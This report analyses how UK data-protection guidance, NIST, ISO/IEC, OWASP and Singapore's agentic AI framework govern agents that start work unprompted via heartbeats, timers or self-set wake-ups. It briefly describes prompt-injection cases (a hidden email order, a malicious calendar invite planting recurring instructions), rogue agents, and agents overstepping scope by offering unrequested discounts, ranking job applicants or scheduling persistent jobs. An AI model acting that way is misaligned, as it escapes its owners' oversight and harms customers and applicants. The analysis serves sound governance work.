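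Here the ICO comes close to addressing unprompted action, but it is concerned with the purpose of a step, and an agent can take such steps in a run that a person requested. The ICO's January press release, *AI'll get that!*, had described shopping agents that make "proactive purchases" without specific prompts, but it set no separate rule for them.

The call closed on 20 November. Malcolm says guidance will follow in spring 2027, and the responses will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO (2026) had told the government in May that the code was a priority for the year. The ICO's *Next steps* separately promised to consult the public on new guidance about automated decisions. Until these texts are final, the ICO's expectations of agents are evidence of how it reads the law, and a firm could dispute them.

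UK regulators have moved faster on supervision than on guidance. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO, according to Legal 500. The ICO and three other regulators, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, had just written to ministers that firms should engage with them before launching personal agents and reassess each product when it changes. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the four also asked businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act and how they will know when it is acting. An earlier paper by the forum called for clear thresholds at which agents defer to people, but Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* notes that the regulators expressly said the paper did not indicate their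 policy.

### The eight grades

The grades are based on the law's wording, so the ICO's expectations do not raise them. The test for whether a general duty covers a control is the same as for the AI Act.

| Control | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | By extension | A purpose specified in advance (GDPR Article 5) and, where the risk is high, a prior impact assessment (Article 35) |
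| Limits on triggers | Absent | No rule on which timers or events may start processing, or who may create them |
| Caps | By extension | No more processing than the purpose requires (Article 25) |
| Tiers of action | Explicit for automated marketing calls, otherwise by extension | Recipient's consent to marketing (PECR regulations 19 and 22; ePrivacy Directive Article 13); human involvement in significant decisions (GDPR Article 22; UK Articles 22A to 22D) |
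| Expiry | Absent | Limits on how long a firm keeps data, but no end date for a user's permission |
| Log of starts | By extension | Controller must be able to demonstrate compliance (Article 5) |
| Notice | By extension | Information for people whose data the firm uses (Articles 13 and 14) |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | By extension | An objection or withdrawn consent binds every later run (Articles 7 and 21) |

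Unlike most of the AI Act's duties, these apply to the invoice agent, but some are limited. The right to object belongs to the person whose data the firm uses and covers only that person's data. If the sole trader objects to marketing at 03:10, the agent must not send him any at 03:30, but it can still run and write to everyone else. The firm's privacy notice must tell him who holds his data and why, but outside significant automated decisions, the firm need not tell him that software wrote the email. He would have to learn that through the AI Act's disclosure rule.

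Logs are likely to become more specific. According to Legal 500, the ICO wants organisations to have "a clear way to identify when an agent is operating", to register each agent to an owner and to be able to reconstruct unexpected behaviour. It also stresses the need to identify the authority under which an agent acted. A firm could hardly do that for the 03:00 email without recording that a timer started the run.

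Users still have to decide when a permission expires. Malcolm advises them to check whether a permission is for a single task or ongoing, and to review their settings regularly. The advice is sensible, but an owner who has forgotten her general instruction is unlikely to follow it.

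## NIST, ISO/IEC and OWASP standards

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly require results and leave the technical means to firms, so technical standards are the natural place to look for details such as who may set an agent's timer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes guidance that companies often adopt voluntarily. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards together. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, is best known for its lists of common software security weaknesses.

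### From fully autonomous to fully manual

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting policies and assigning responsibility), Map (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), Measure (assessing those risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them).

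The framework defines an AI system much as the EU AI Act does, except that the system works "for a given set of objectives". This definition covers the small firm's agent whether or not anyone prompts it. The owner gave the agent the objective of keeping the paperwork in order, and chasing the invoice served that objective, although one could argue that a goal the agent sets itself is not "given" by anyone.

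A NIST appendix on how people and AI work together describes arrangements ranging "from fully autonomous to fully manual". Its examples are systems that make a decision themselves, defer it to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. These differ in who settles a question once it has come up, but not in who raised it, so the range describes autonomy and not initiative.

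NIST's example of a system that may need no human oversight is a model that improves video compression. It works without supervision, but usually only because someone wanted to send or watch a video. The invoice agent, by contrast, wakes 48 times a day without being prompted, but it drafts an email and waits for approval, so it would be near the manual end of the range. "Fully manual" presumably implies that a person starts everything, so that end of the range does cover initiative. But the range has no place for an agent with a lot of initiative and little autonomy.

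The framework's more detailed outcomes have the same gap. Under Govern, an organisation should define the roles of people and AI in each arrangement. A firm could use this to write "no runs between six in the evening and eight in the morning", but a firm that never considered when its agent may run would also satisfy it. The Manage function is more useful because it includes having a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, as an accounts agent's ranking of job applicants would be. Deactivating a system implies more than interrupting its current run, so this outcome gives more support than the AI Act's "halt" to a stop that cancels future wake-ups.

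NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics concerns how an agent starts acting.

### NIST turns to agents

In August 2025, NIST (2025) published a taxonomy of agents' tools. It sorts them by level of access (read-only, limited write or unrestricted write) and by whether the environment is trusted. A deep-research tool, for example, only reads but works in an untrusted environment. The taxonomy has no category for who started the run, but a developer could use it to restrict unprompted runs to read-only tools, as OpenAI does with proactive research in dots.

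In January 2026, NIST issued a request for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Okta, Twilio and other companies wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, with narrow permissions that could be revoked at machine speed. Respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were a foundation but did not fully cover agents.

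Revoking an agent's access quickly would limit what it could do without stopping it entirely. An agent that lost access to the mailbox would still wake at the next heartbeat, but it could work only on what it had already saved or could still reach elsewhere.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its subject as agents "capable of autonomous actions" that work securely on behalf of users. The initiative is a programme of work and sets no rules. Its first strategic pillar, according to NIST's page *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, is to support industry-led standards, partly through technical meetings and analyses of gaps in existing standards.

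### Who launched the 03:00 run?

NIST's most developed work on agents concerns identity, meaning how a computer system determines which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They describe agentic architectures as ones that "take in some set of instructions", gather further context, possibly act and "return a response".

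That description fits a prompted agent best. A heartbeat run fits it only if the standing prompt from the agent's own software counts as instructions. Even then, there may be nobody to receive the response at 03:00. The paper also mentions "autonomous action in response to an input", and a timer signal could count as an input, but the paper never discusses timers, schedules or who may create them.

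Two of its proposals would still help an investigator. One is to record where user prompts and other input data came from. If a stranger's email woke the invoice agent, the record would identify that email. A timer supplies no data, so it could easily go unrecorded. The other is to link each action to the human authorisation behind it. For the 03:00 email, that would be the owner's general instruction in January. The link helps to show who is responsible, but not whether she wanted the customer to have a discount.

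According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the concept paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles based partly on those responses. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent's actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter, and its permissions should be decided separately from the actions it attempts.

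The last of these principles would move limits out of files such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which the model itself interprets. Tracing an agent to whoever launched it helps less with unprompted runs. The owner launched the invoice agent months ago, so a log built on this principle alone would give her name both for an email she dictated at 09:00 and for one the agent initiated at 03:00. She also may not have chosen when the agent runs. Anthropic set the schedule for Duet, which she installed, and an agent with a self-set wake-up chooses its own time.

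The principles were published as a blog post, and Biometric Update reports that NIST admits current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. A practice guide is due to follow. In mid-November, the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments".

### Short-lived keys and long-lived permission

An earlier post in the same series, NIST's *Back to the Future*, comes closer to addressing expiry. It warns against giving agents long-lived API keys, which are fixed strings of characters that let any program holding them use a service. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and also mentions "least standing privilege", the principle of keeping as little access as possible permanently available.

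This protects well against theft, but short-lived credentials can be issued under a permission that never expires. Suppose the firm's agent gets a new ten-minute credential at every half-hourly heartbeat. The credential issued at 03:00 is useless to a thief after 03:10, but the system issues another at 03:30. Common uses of OAuth, the authorisation standard that NIST recommends, allow this without asking the user again. Over a year, the agent would receive 17,520 credentials based on one instruction.

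To make her permission expire, the system would have to stop issuing new credentials after a set date unless she renewed her permission. The post does not discuss this, nor does it explain how just-in-time access, which a system grants only when someone needs it, would apply to an agent that decides for itself when it needs access.

Like Anthropic, NIST also warns of approval fatigue. It says developers are working on solutions, including approved "flight plans" that set out an agent's actions in advance. If the owner asks the agent at nine to deal with late payers, she can approve its plan and let it work. If the agent starts unprompted at 03:00, she is asleep, so either the plan waits until morning or she approves a single plan in advance to cover every night.

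A nightly plan is also standing authority, but it would be narrower than "keep the paperwork in order". If the plan covered only reminders for the full price, software could block the 5% discount as a departure from it. The plan would still allow a reminder to a customer who had agreed a later date by telephone.

### The overlays for agents

NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for most US federal information systems. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. NIST has planned overlays for agents since 2025, but as of December 2026 it had not published a draft.

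NIST (2026) released an annotated outline in January that places the overlay for single and multiple agents last in a series of five reports. NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and, if resources allowed, to finish the series in 2027. But the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists only the January outline for predictive AI, with no full drafts, and still calls the agent overlays "proposed use cases". The project got its new name in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

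The short descriptions on NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page don't suggest that the agent overlays will cover what starts an agent acting. They describe agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with limited human supervision" and, where there are several agents, coordinate with each other. If the drafters keep to these descriptions, the overlays will be built around autonomy.

The January outline is somewhat relevant to the job applicants, because one of its two examples is software that scans CVs and does the first round of screening. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The night-time ranking might not compromise any of them, since the agent has permission to read the folder, doesn't alter any applications and doesn't lock anyone out.

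Least privilege would protect the applicants better. It means giving users, services and models only the access they need for their assigned functions. An accounts agent has no recruitment function, so it shouldn't be able to open the folder, whatever triggered it. This is simpler than any control on how the agent starts, but the owner has to know the folder exists.

Some controls already in the catalogue fit unprompted runs, even though NIST did not write them for agents:

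- Audit records must establish the source of an event. If the event is the start of a run, the source could be a timer, a stranger's email or the agent itself.
- Organisations must review users' privileges periodically and remove those no longer needed. If the agent's account counts as a user, this works against a forgotten permission.
- They must disable accounts that have been inactive for a set period. This rule would never catch a heartbeat agent, which uses its account 48 times a day however long ago its owner forgot about it.
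- For high-impact systems, they must enforce conditions on the use of certain accounts, and NIST mentions limits by time of day. The owner could use this to confine the agent to working hours, but the organisation chooses the conditions and need not choose that one.

The first three belong to the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which NIST assumes organisations will have in place before they use an overlay.

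### Uninstructed and unprompted actions

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. They apply when an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

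That sounds like self-initiated action, but the two differ in both directions.

| What the agent does | Did someone ask at the time? | Is it "uninstructed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the reminder and discount its owner scheduled for every night | No | No |
| Follows an order hidden in an email that arrived overnight | No | No, because an attacker directed it |
| Emails a customer when asked only to reconcile the accounts | Yes | Yes |
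| Thinks of a discount at 03:00 and offers it | No | Probably |

Even the last of these would probably not be an incident, since 5% off one bill is hardly significant. But the policies an agent compromises may be implicit, and the examples include unauthorised communications with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions. The case for calling it an incident would be much stronger if the agent offered every customer 50% off.

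The practices come closest to controlling when agents start in their guidance on "persistence", a security term for ways code can relaunch itself or regain access later. Under this guidance, organisations should map and restrict these mechanisms. A wake-up that an agent sets for itself does much the same thing for innocent reasons. Following the guidance in the two-week study of OpenClaw agents would have meant finding Ash's endlessly looping scripts and the job that Flux scheduled to check for messages.

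According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps also include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. An agent with a wake-up still pending would not meet that condition. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks. Deployers can apply the practices too, but the owner of a small firm is unlikely to think that her invoice agent needs containing.

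### What an ISO/IEC certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI, as ISO 9001 is for quality. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work with AI, not for particular products. Management adopts an AI policy, and staff assess the risks and the effects on people. The organisation chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects what does not. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation records which ones it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

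An agent's developer could earn a certificate without setting any rule for runs the agent starts itself. The developer might identify unwanted emails as a risk, decide to reduce it by testing the model more thoroughly, document the decision and review it every year. An auditor would find this process in order, even though nobody had to decide whether the agent should wake every 30 minutes, every five minutes or never. A more cautious developer could use the same process to limit every timer and earn the same certificate.

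It is reasonable for the standard to have no clause about agent heartbeats, because it has to suit hospitals as well as software companies, and such a clause would look odd in most of the organisations that use it. But as a result, customers can learn very little from a certificate about when an agent will start.

Two controls in the annex do apply to unprompted work. Organisations should keep event logs at least while a system is in use, and make sure systems are used as intended. In the job applicant example, it was unclear under the AI Act whether anyone had changed the agent's purpose. Under the second control, the organisation using the agent has to keep it to its intended use, so it matters less who thought of ranking the applicants.

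ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, is about controllability, the property that lets a person or another external agent intervene in an AI system's operation. A controller is whoever has authority to intervene, and does so at control points, such as a switch or a command. The specification also covers how to transfer control from one controller to another, the resources this requires and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer.

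When an automated car hands control to its driver, for example, the driver needs to see what the car is doing and have time to react. The invoice agent has nobody to hand control to at 03:00. But the specification allows for non-human controllers, so the OpenClaw gateway could arguably act as one when it enforces active hours. Control over a heartbeat agent would then have to be in place in software before the owner went to bed.

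The specification also covers whether a controller can observe a system's state and move it from one state to another. Waking is a change from idle to working, so these concepts could support a rule that no agent may wake itself, but the specification contains no such rule. It handles stopping better, because an agent that leaves its stopped state at the next heartbeat, without any action by its controller, is not really under control.

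### Least agency and rogue agents

OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its principle of least agency extends least privilege from access to autonomy, so that developers give an agent no more freedom to act than its task needs.

This principle gives the owner the best reason in these standards to question her agent's heartbeat. If she reads the agent's work at nine, one run at half past eight would give her nearly everything that 48 runs a day do. At the illustrative error rate of 1% per run, her daily chance of at least one unwanted act would fall from about 38% to 1%. But OWASP states the principle in terms of autonomy, so a developer could claim to meet it with an agent that wakes all night but only writes drafts.

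The tenth entry on the list is rogue agents, which depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully or deceptively. The remedies include logs that nobody can alter, behaviour monitoring, and ways to shut an agent down and revoke its credentials. Most of these would help whether or not someone prompted the agent. But the invoice agent would be hard to recognise as rogue, because it deceives nobody and is doing roughly what it was told. Even with behaviour monitoring, a payment reminder sent at 03:00 would look like normal work for an accounts assistant.

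The OWASP list includes timers as a means of attack. In one scenario under the first entry, on hijacked goals, a malicious calendar invitation plants an instruction that recurs every morning and gradually shifts the agent's priorities. This is similar to the case in which a stranger got Ash to set up permanent monitoring. OWASP's remedies for hijacking concentrate on untrusted content and changes to the agent's goals, so they would probably catch the planted instruction. If an agent created the same recurring task on its own, there would be no malicious content to detect.

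### Where should the check run?

Several commenters on NIST's August post raised a more general objection. One wrote that a system may authorise an agent at one moment, but "execution doesn't stay where it started", because the agent can switch tools or find another path to its goal. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that a system should establish the agent's authority before each consequential act and refuse to proceed if it cannot. A commenter from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, doubted that guidance could change anything unless the safe option was also the easiest.

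Some of these critics have products to sell, but their objection fits the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 well. Both describe what an organisation should achieve but do not specify where in the software a check must happen. A check on the 03:00 email could run before the timer starts the agent, before the agent opens the mailbox, before it sends the email or the next morning, but only the first would control whether the agent starts.

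*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies a deployed agent. The file lists what the agent may and may not do, its obligations and the evidence it must produce, and maps these rules to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Software can validate the file automatically, and developers can track its versions.

A Policy Card is written before a run happens, so it cannot record what started the run, but it could require the agent's software to produce that record as evidence. A developer could also write a rule that forbids emails to customers in runs started by a timer. The rule would work only if software outside the agent enforces it and can identify the trigger. If the model merely reads the card, the card only gives it instructions, as SOUL.md does, in a better organised form.

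*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) offers a more general model, in which software evaluates each step before the agent takes it. A policy is a function of four things:

*π*(agent identity, path so far, proposed next action, organisational state) → probability of a violation

The path is the sequence of steps the agent has already taken. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path, and instructions in a prompt influence which paths are likely but do not check them. Including the path helps the job applicants. Opening a folder and saving a file are both harmless steps, and OPPO's TopoClaw would allow them. A policy that uses the whole path could detect that the agent has just read 60 CVs and is about to save an ordered list of names.

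Where the path begins determines whether the model can record what started a run. If the path contains only the agent's own steps, it is empty at the start, whether a request or a heartbeat started the run. The function is deterministic, so identical inputs always produce the same probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an offer of 5% off has a 5% chance of breaking the firm's policy when the owner asked for it and a 60% chance when nobody did, and that half of the offers are of each kind. A policy that can't distinguish the two cases would have to give both about 33%. If the software blocks anything above 20%, it stops the emails the owner requested, but if it blocks only what is above 50%, it lets the 03:00 email through.

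A developer can easily fix this by making the trigger the first entry in the path or storing it in the organisational state. The function can then return a different value for each case. The model allows this but does not require it.

Timing is also a problem, because the function evaluates actions that an agent proposes and so runs only once the agent is active. It could cover wake-ups that an agent sets for itself if the software treated "schedule a run for 03:30" as an action like any other. It could also cap daily runs if the organisational state counted those already made that day. It could not evaluate a heartbeat set by the developer, because no agent proposes it.

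### The eight grades

Each body gets one grade per control, based on its published texts taken together. The grades exclude Policy Cards and the path model because they are research proposals. The NIST grades cover the risk framework, the SP 800-53 catalogue and the 2026 agent publications, but not the planned overlays. The ISO/IEC grades are more tentative than NIST's because ISO sells the full texts and makes only parts, such as the scope and definitions, free to read. The OWASP grades depend on how binding one considers a list of recommended measures.

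| Control | NIST | ISO/IEC | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Absent | Absent | By extension: least agency |
| Limits on triggers | By extension: restrictions on persistence | Absent | By extension: protection against planted instructions |
| Caps | Absent: limits on hours are optional | Absent | By extension: limits on the use of tools |
| Tiers of action | By extension: people involved when the stakes rise | Absent: a power to intervene, but no duty to wait | By extension: approval for high-impact actions |
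| Expiry | By extension: periodic review of privileges | Absent | By extension: short-lived permissions |
| Log of starts | By extension: source of each event | By extension: event logs | By extension: logs that nobody can alter |
| Notice | By extension: transparency to people who deal with the system | By extension: information for users and others affected | Absent |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | By extension: deactivation and containment | By extension: controllability | By extension: shutdown and revocation |

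OWASP does better than ISO/IEC here partly because it writes for developers, who can act on advice about a particular tool or credential. Its one clear gap is in telling people that software has contacted them, which may be because it focuses on security. The sole trader who receives an unexpected discount has not been attacked, and the firm's systems are no less safe if he doesn't know that software wrote to him.

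NIST could make at least two of its grades explicit without creating a new control. The proposed overlay format has room for recommended settings and for discussion of how a control applies to a particular technology. In the agent overlay, NIST could name timers and self-set wake-ups as event sources that audit records must identify. It could also recommend a maximum time before someone has to review an agent's permission to run unprompted.

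## Singapore's framework for agents and other governments' guidance

NIST has not yet drafted its overlays for agents, but Singapore has had a complete framework for them since January 2026. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. The agency published version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

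The framework has four dimensions:

- *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, and limits the tools and data the agent can reach.
- *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* It divides responsibility among its staff and suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
- *Implement technical controls and processes.* It builds limits into the software, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and then monitors it.
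- *Enable end-user responsibility.* It tells people what the agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

IMDA suggests separate duties for senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The owner of the small firm with the invoice agent has all of these duties, except those she can leave to her supplier.

### How an agent acts, but not when

IMDA describes agents as usually planning and acting over several steps "to achieve a user-defined goal". The invoice agent fits this loosely, since the owner defined the goal of tidy paperwork but the agent added the discount. Because IMDA wrote "usually", its description doesn't exclude an agent that fits only loosely.

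The framework then distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is the "degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal". Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA uses four levels of human involvement and refers readers to the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

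A chart in the framework plots versions of a software engineering agent by action-space and autonomy. An agent's position is the same whether its owner or a heartbeat starts it, so the chart would need a third axis to show initiative.

Singapore's framework lists factors that make harm more likely, including autonomy, complex tasks and contact with outside systems, but not the number of runs. A heartbeat can therefore raise the daily risk by making the agent run more often, without changing any listed factor. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the agent's owner could add frequency.

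The advice on managing changes has a similar gap. "Autonomy adjustments" may require a full governance review, but a firm could reasonably treat switching on a heartbeat as a minor settings change, because it doesn't alter how an agent decides on its steps.

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools and handles errors. These tests mostly depend on someone having set a task. To test a heartbeat agent, a developer would also have to leave it running overnight without instructions, with access to, for example, an overdue invoice and a folder of job applications, and see which tasks it takes on.

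### Five searches

Searching the framework for five words that might lead to a rule on starts, including their variants, gives these results:

| Word | What the search finds | A rule on what starts an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Nothing | No |
| Trigger | Legal liability, alert thresholds, reasons to review a change, and one bank's agents | Yes, the bank's |
| Schedule | Agents that arrange meetings and interviews, and alerts that staff review at a set time | No |
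| Event | Security threats, logged events and staff events | No |
| Initiate | Change reviews, a testing project, HR agents that may not initiate changes to staff records, and the same bank's agents | Yes, the bank's |

OCBC's private banking subsidiary uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents read tax submissions, company reports and property documents, and staff check the memos. OCBC gives each agent a narrow task and no authority to make decisions. It also has a rule headed "No self-initiation of actions", under which agents run "only when triggered by predefined workflows".

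This rule does limit when an agent can start, though it allows more than its heading suggests. A timer or a newly arrived document could trigger a predefined workflow, so an agent might still run at 03:00 without anyone asking. The rule excludes agents choosing their own tasks or wake-ups. The owner's nightly instruction to remind anyone more than 30 days late would be allowed. A heartbeat combined with "keep the paperwork in order" probably would not, because no workflow defines what the agent does after it wakes. Whether a person chose the task seems a sensible place to draw the line.

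OCBC also loses very little by adopting the rule, because its staff need a memo only when there is a client to check. Applying the rule to Claude Duet would remove much of what Anthropic is selling. IMDA presents the rule as one bank's design and does not recommend it to everyone.

Another case study in the framework describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company with 26 agents that run around the clock, send morning briefings, and monitor and fix network problems. IMDA uses the company to show why an agent that talks to outsiders needs extra safeguards, but does not comment on agents working all night inside the firm.

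### Would the coding safeguards work at night?

Tencent's cloud business developed CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. CodeBuddy takes instructions in plain language, so a person normally starts it. Tencent's default approvals last for different lengths of time, and this would matter a great deal if a timer started the agent instead.

| Action | Default approval | Effect in an unprompted run |
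|---|---|---|
| Reading files | None needed | The agent could read all night |
| Editing files | Lasts for one session | The agent would have to wait, if each wake-up opens a new session |
| Running a command | Permanent for that project or command | A daytime approval would also cover the night |
| Fetching something from the network | Needed | The agent would have to wait, unless someone had loosened the setting |

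A permanent approval is convenient when a developer is at the keyboard and can see what the command is for. In an unprompted run, it authorizes the agent to use that command indefinitely. CodeBuddy does ask again if an approved command looks suspicious, for example when a routine download has an extra instruction attached. That check would still work in an unprompted run, but it would miss an ordinary-looking command that nobody wanted run.

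GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding assistants in phases. It began in October 2025 with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on lower-risk systems and without MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and then to contractors, and gradually adds approved MCP servers.

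Developers presumably prompt these assistants, but most of the safeguards would still work if an agent started without a prompt, because they limit what the agent can reach. An agent with no connection to a mail server can't email a customer, whether or not anyone prompted it. GovTech also lets users choose sandboxes in which agents run some commands without asking, and these suit unattended work better than approvals do. User training would help less, since there may be no user present.

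GovTech's phases don't separate prompted work from work the agent starts itself. GovTech could have allowed prompted work first, scheduled tasks later and heartbeats last. IMDA's general advice on gradual deployment also omits this distinction and covers only users, tools and systems. The omission matters for Claude Code, which can now run scheduled tasks and set its own wake-ups. The case study doesn't mention whether GovTech permits either.

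### The 03:00 email and the applicants

If the owner followed the framework, the 03:00 email would not go out. IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data among the irreversible actions that should require human approval. It also recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable, as the owner is while asleep. The AI Act requires no approval for this email, and data protection law would probably allow it as a service message.

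The owner would find the draft in the morning and might approve it without reading it. To detect this problem, the framework suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's proposals and how long they take. Few rejections or very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. By that standard, the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code would deserve a closer look. The owner would have to check her own approvals, although her software could show her if she had approved a dozen drafts in a minute.

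Singapore's framework protects the job applicants better than most of the earlier texts do. IMDA's examples of behaviour that should need approval include an agent accessing a database "outside of its work scope". An accounts agent that opens a folder of job applications arguably does this, and the checkpoint would come before the agent ranks the applicants. But the checkpoint works only if the owner has defined the agent's scope more narrowly than "keep the paperwork in order".

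One of the framework's case studies is about X0PA, which sells recruitment software. X0PA keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and shows them the reasons for each ranking. This helps recruiters who know they are using a ranking tool, but the owner may not know that her accounts agent has ranked anyone.

### Permission that has to be renewed

According to IMDA, an agent's authorisations should generally be "time- or session-bound". This seems to go further than NIST's advice on short-lived keys, because it limits how long the permission lasts as well as the credential that proves it.

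Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, shows how this could work. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that specifies the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. The company routes the agent's every action through secure hardware, which blocks anything outside those terms. Even if a timer started the agent the following month, it would have no authority to pay anyone until the director issued a new credential.

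The small firm's owner could do something similar without special hardware. Once a month, she would authorise reminders to named customers at the full price, and the software would block the 5% discount. Her general instruction from January would expire in February. She would still need to remember the customer who had agreed a later date by telephone, but she would have 12 chances a year to remember.

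### Advice on OpenClaw

On 14 May, IMDA had also published *Case Study* (2026), which gives advice on deploying OpenClaw. It never mentions the heartbeat, timers or scheduled jobs. The same five searches find only references to calendars, a test of whether approvals are correctly triggered, and advice on what to do in the event of a compromise. The case study warns that OpenClaw may send sensitive data to a model provider "in response to user prompts", but a heartbeat can also send such data without a prompt.

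Several of its recommendations would nevertheless restrain an agent that starts itself:

- The owner should not leave the agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can execute commands or access accounts. In such cases IMDA suggests oversight, monitoring or "time-bound operations". OpenClaw's active hours would be one way to comply.
- Kill switches and logging should run in a separate system that the agent cannot change. An owner would need to protect the heartbeat interval and the list of scheduled jobs in the same way. IMDA does not list these.
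- The owner should restrict messaging channels so that the agent doesn't act on messages from untrusted people. This limits who can start a run, at least by that route.
- Where possible, the owner should have the system enforce approvals for external communications and not rely only on a prompt.
- OpenClaw's logs should go to a permanent folder. The default folder empties whenever the computer restarts, which would also erase any evidence of what woke the agent.

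Singapore's Cyber Security Agency refers to the case study in its advisory on autonomous agents. The advisory recommends least privilege, trusted add-ons, human approval and regular updates, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*.

### The eight grades

The grades cover version 1.5, including its case studies. OCBC's rule counts as explicit because it mentions self-initiated action, but the table marks it separately from advice meant for every organisation.

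| Control | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Explicit in one case study, otherwise absent | OCBC's ban on self-initiation |
| Limits on triggers | Explicit in one case study, otherwise by extension | OCBC's predefined workflows; restricted messaging channels for OpenClaw |
| Caps | By extension | Rate limits on tools; no long unsupervised running for OpenClaw |
| Tiers of action | By extension | Human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
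| Expiry | By extension | Time- or session-bound authorisations |
| Log of starts | By extension | Logs of agent behaviour; a record of the capacity in which the agent acts |
| Notice | By extension | Declaration that a person is dealing with an agent |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | By extension | Procedures to take an agent offline, or halt it until a person has reviewed the problem |

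IMDA comes close to addressing unprompted action explicitly when it asks organisations to log whether an agent acts "independently or on behalf of a specified human user". The log would name the owner for an email she dictated at 09:00. A developer could defend either entry for the 03:00 email, because the agent was acting on the owner's general instruction but nobody had asked for that message. A separate field recording what triggered each action would avoid this ambiguity.

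The sole trader should be notified, because the framework covers people outside the organisation who deal with its agents. It recommends a declaration in the user interface at the point of interaction. An email has no such interface, so the declaration would have to be in the message itself.

### What changed in May, and what "voluntary" means

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that the update incorporates industry feedback and adds new practices and case studies. More than 60 companies commented. The additions include a discussion of risks from several agents working together, the measurements of reviewers' behaviour, the advice on managing changes, and an explanation of when to prefer limits in software to instructions in a prompt.

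The May update also added OCBC's case study, which contains the framework's only wording on self-initiated action. IMDA still invites feedback and further case studies, so a firm that runs agents on a heartbeat could submit its own rules on timers for a later version.

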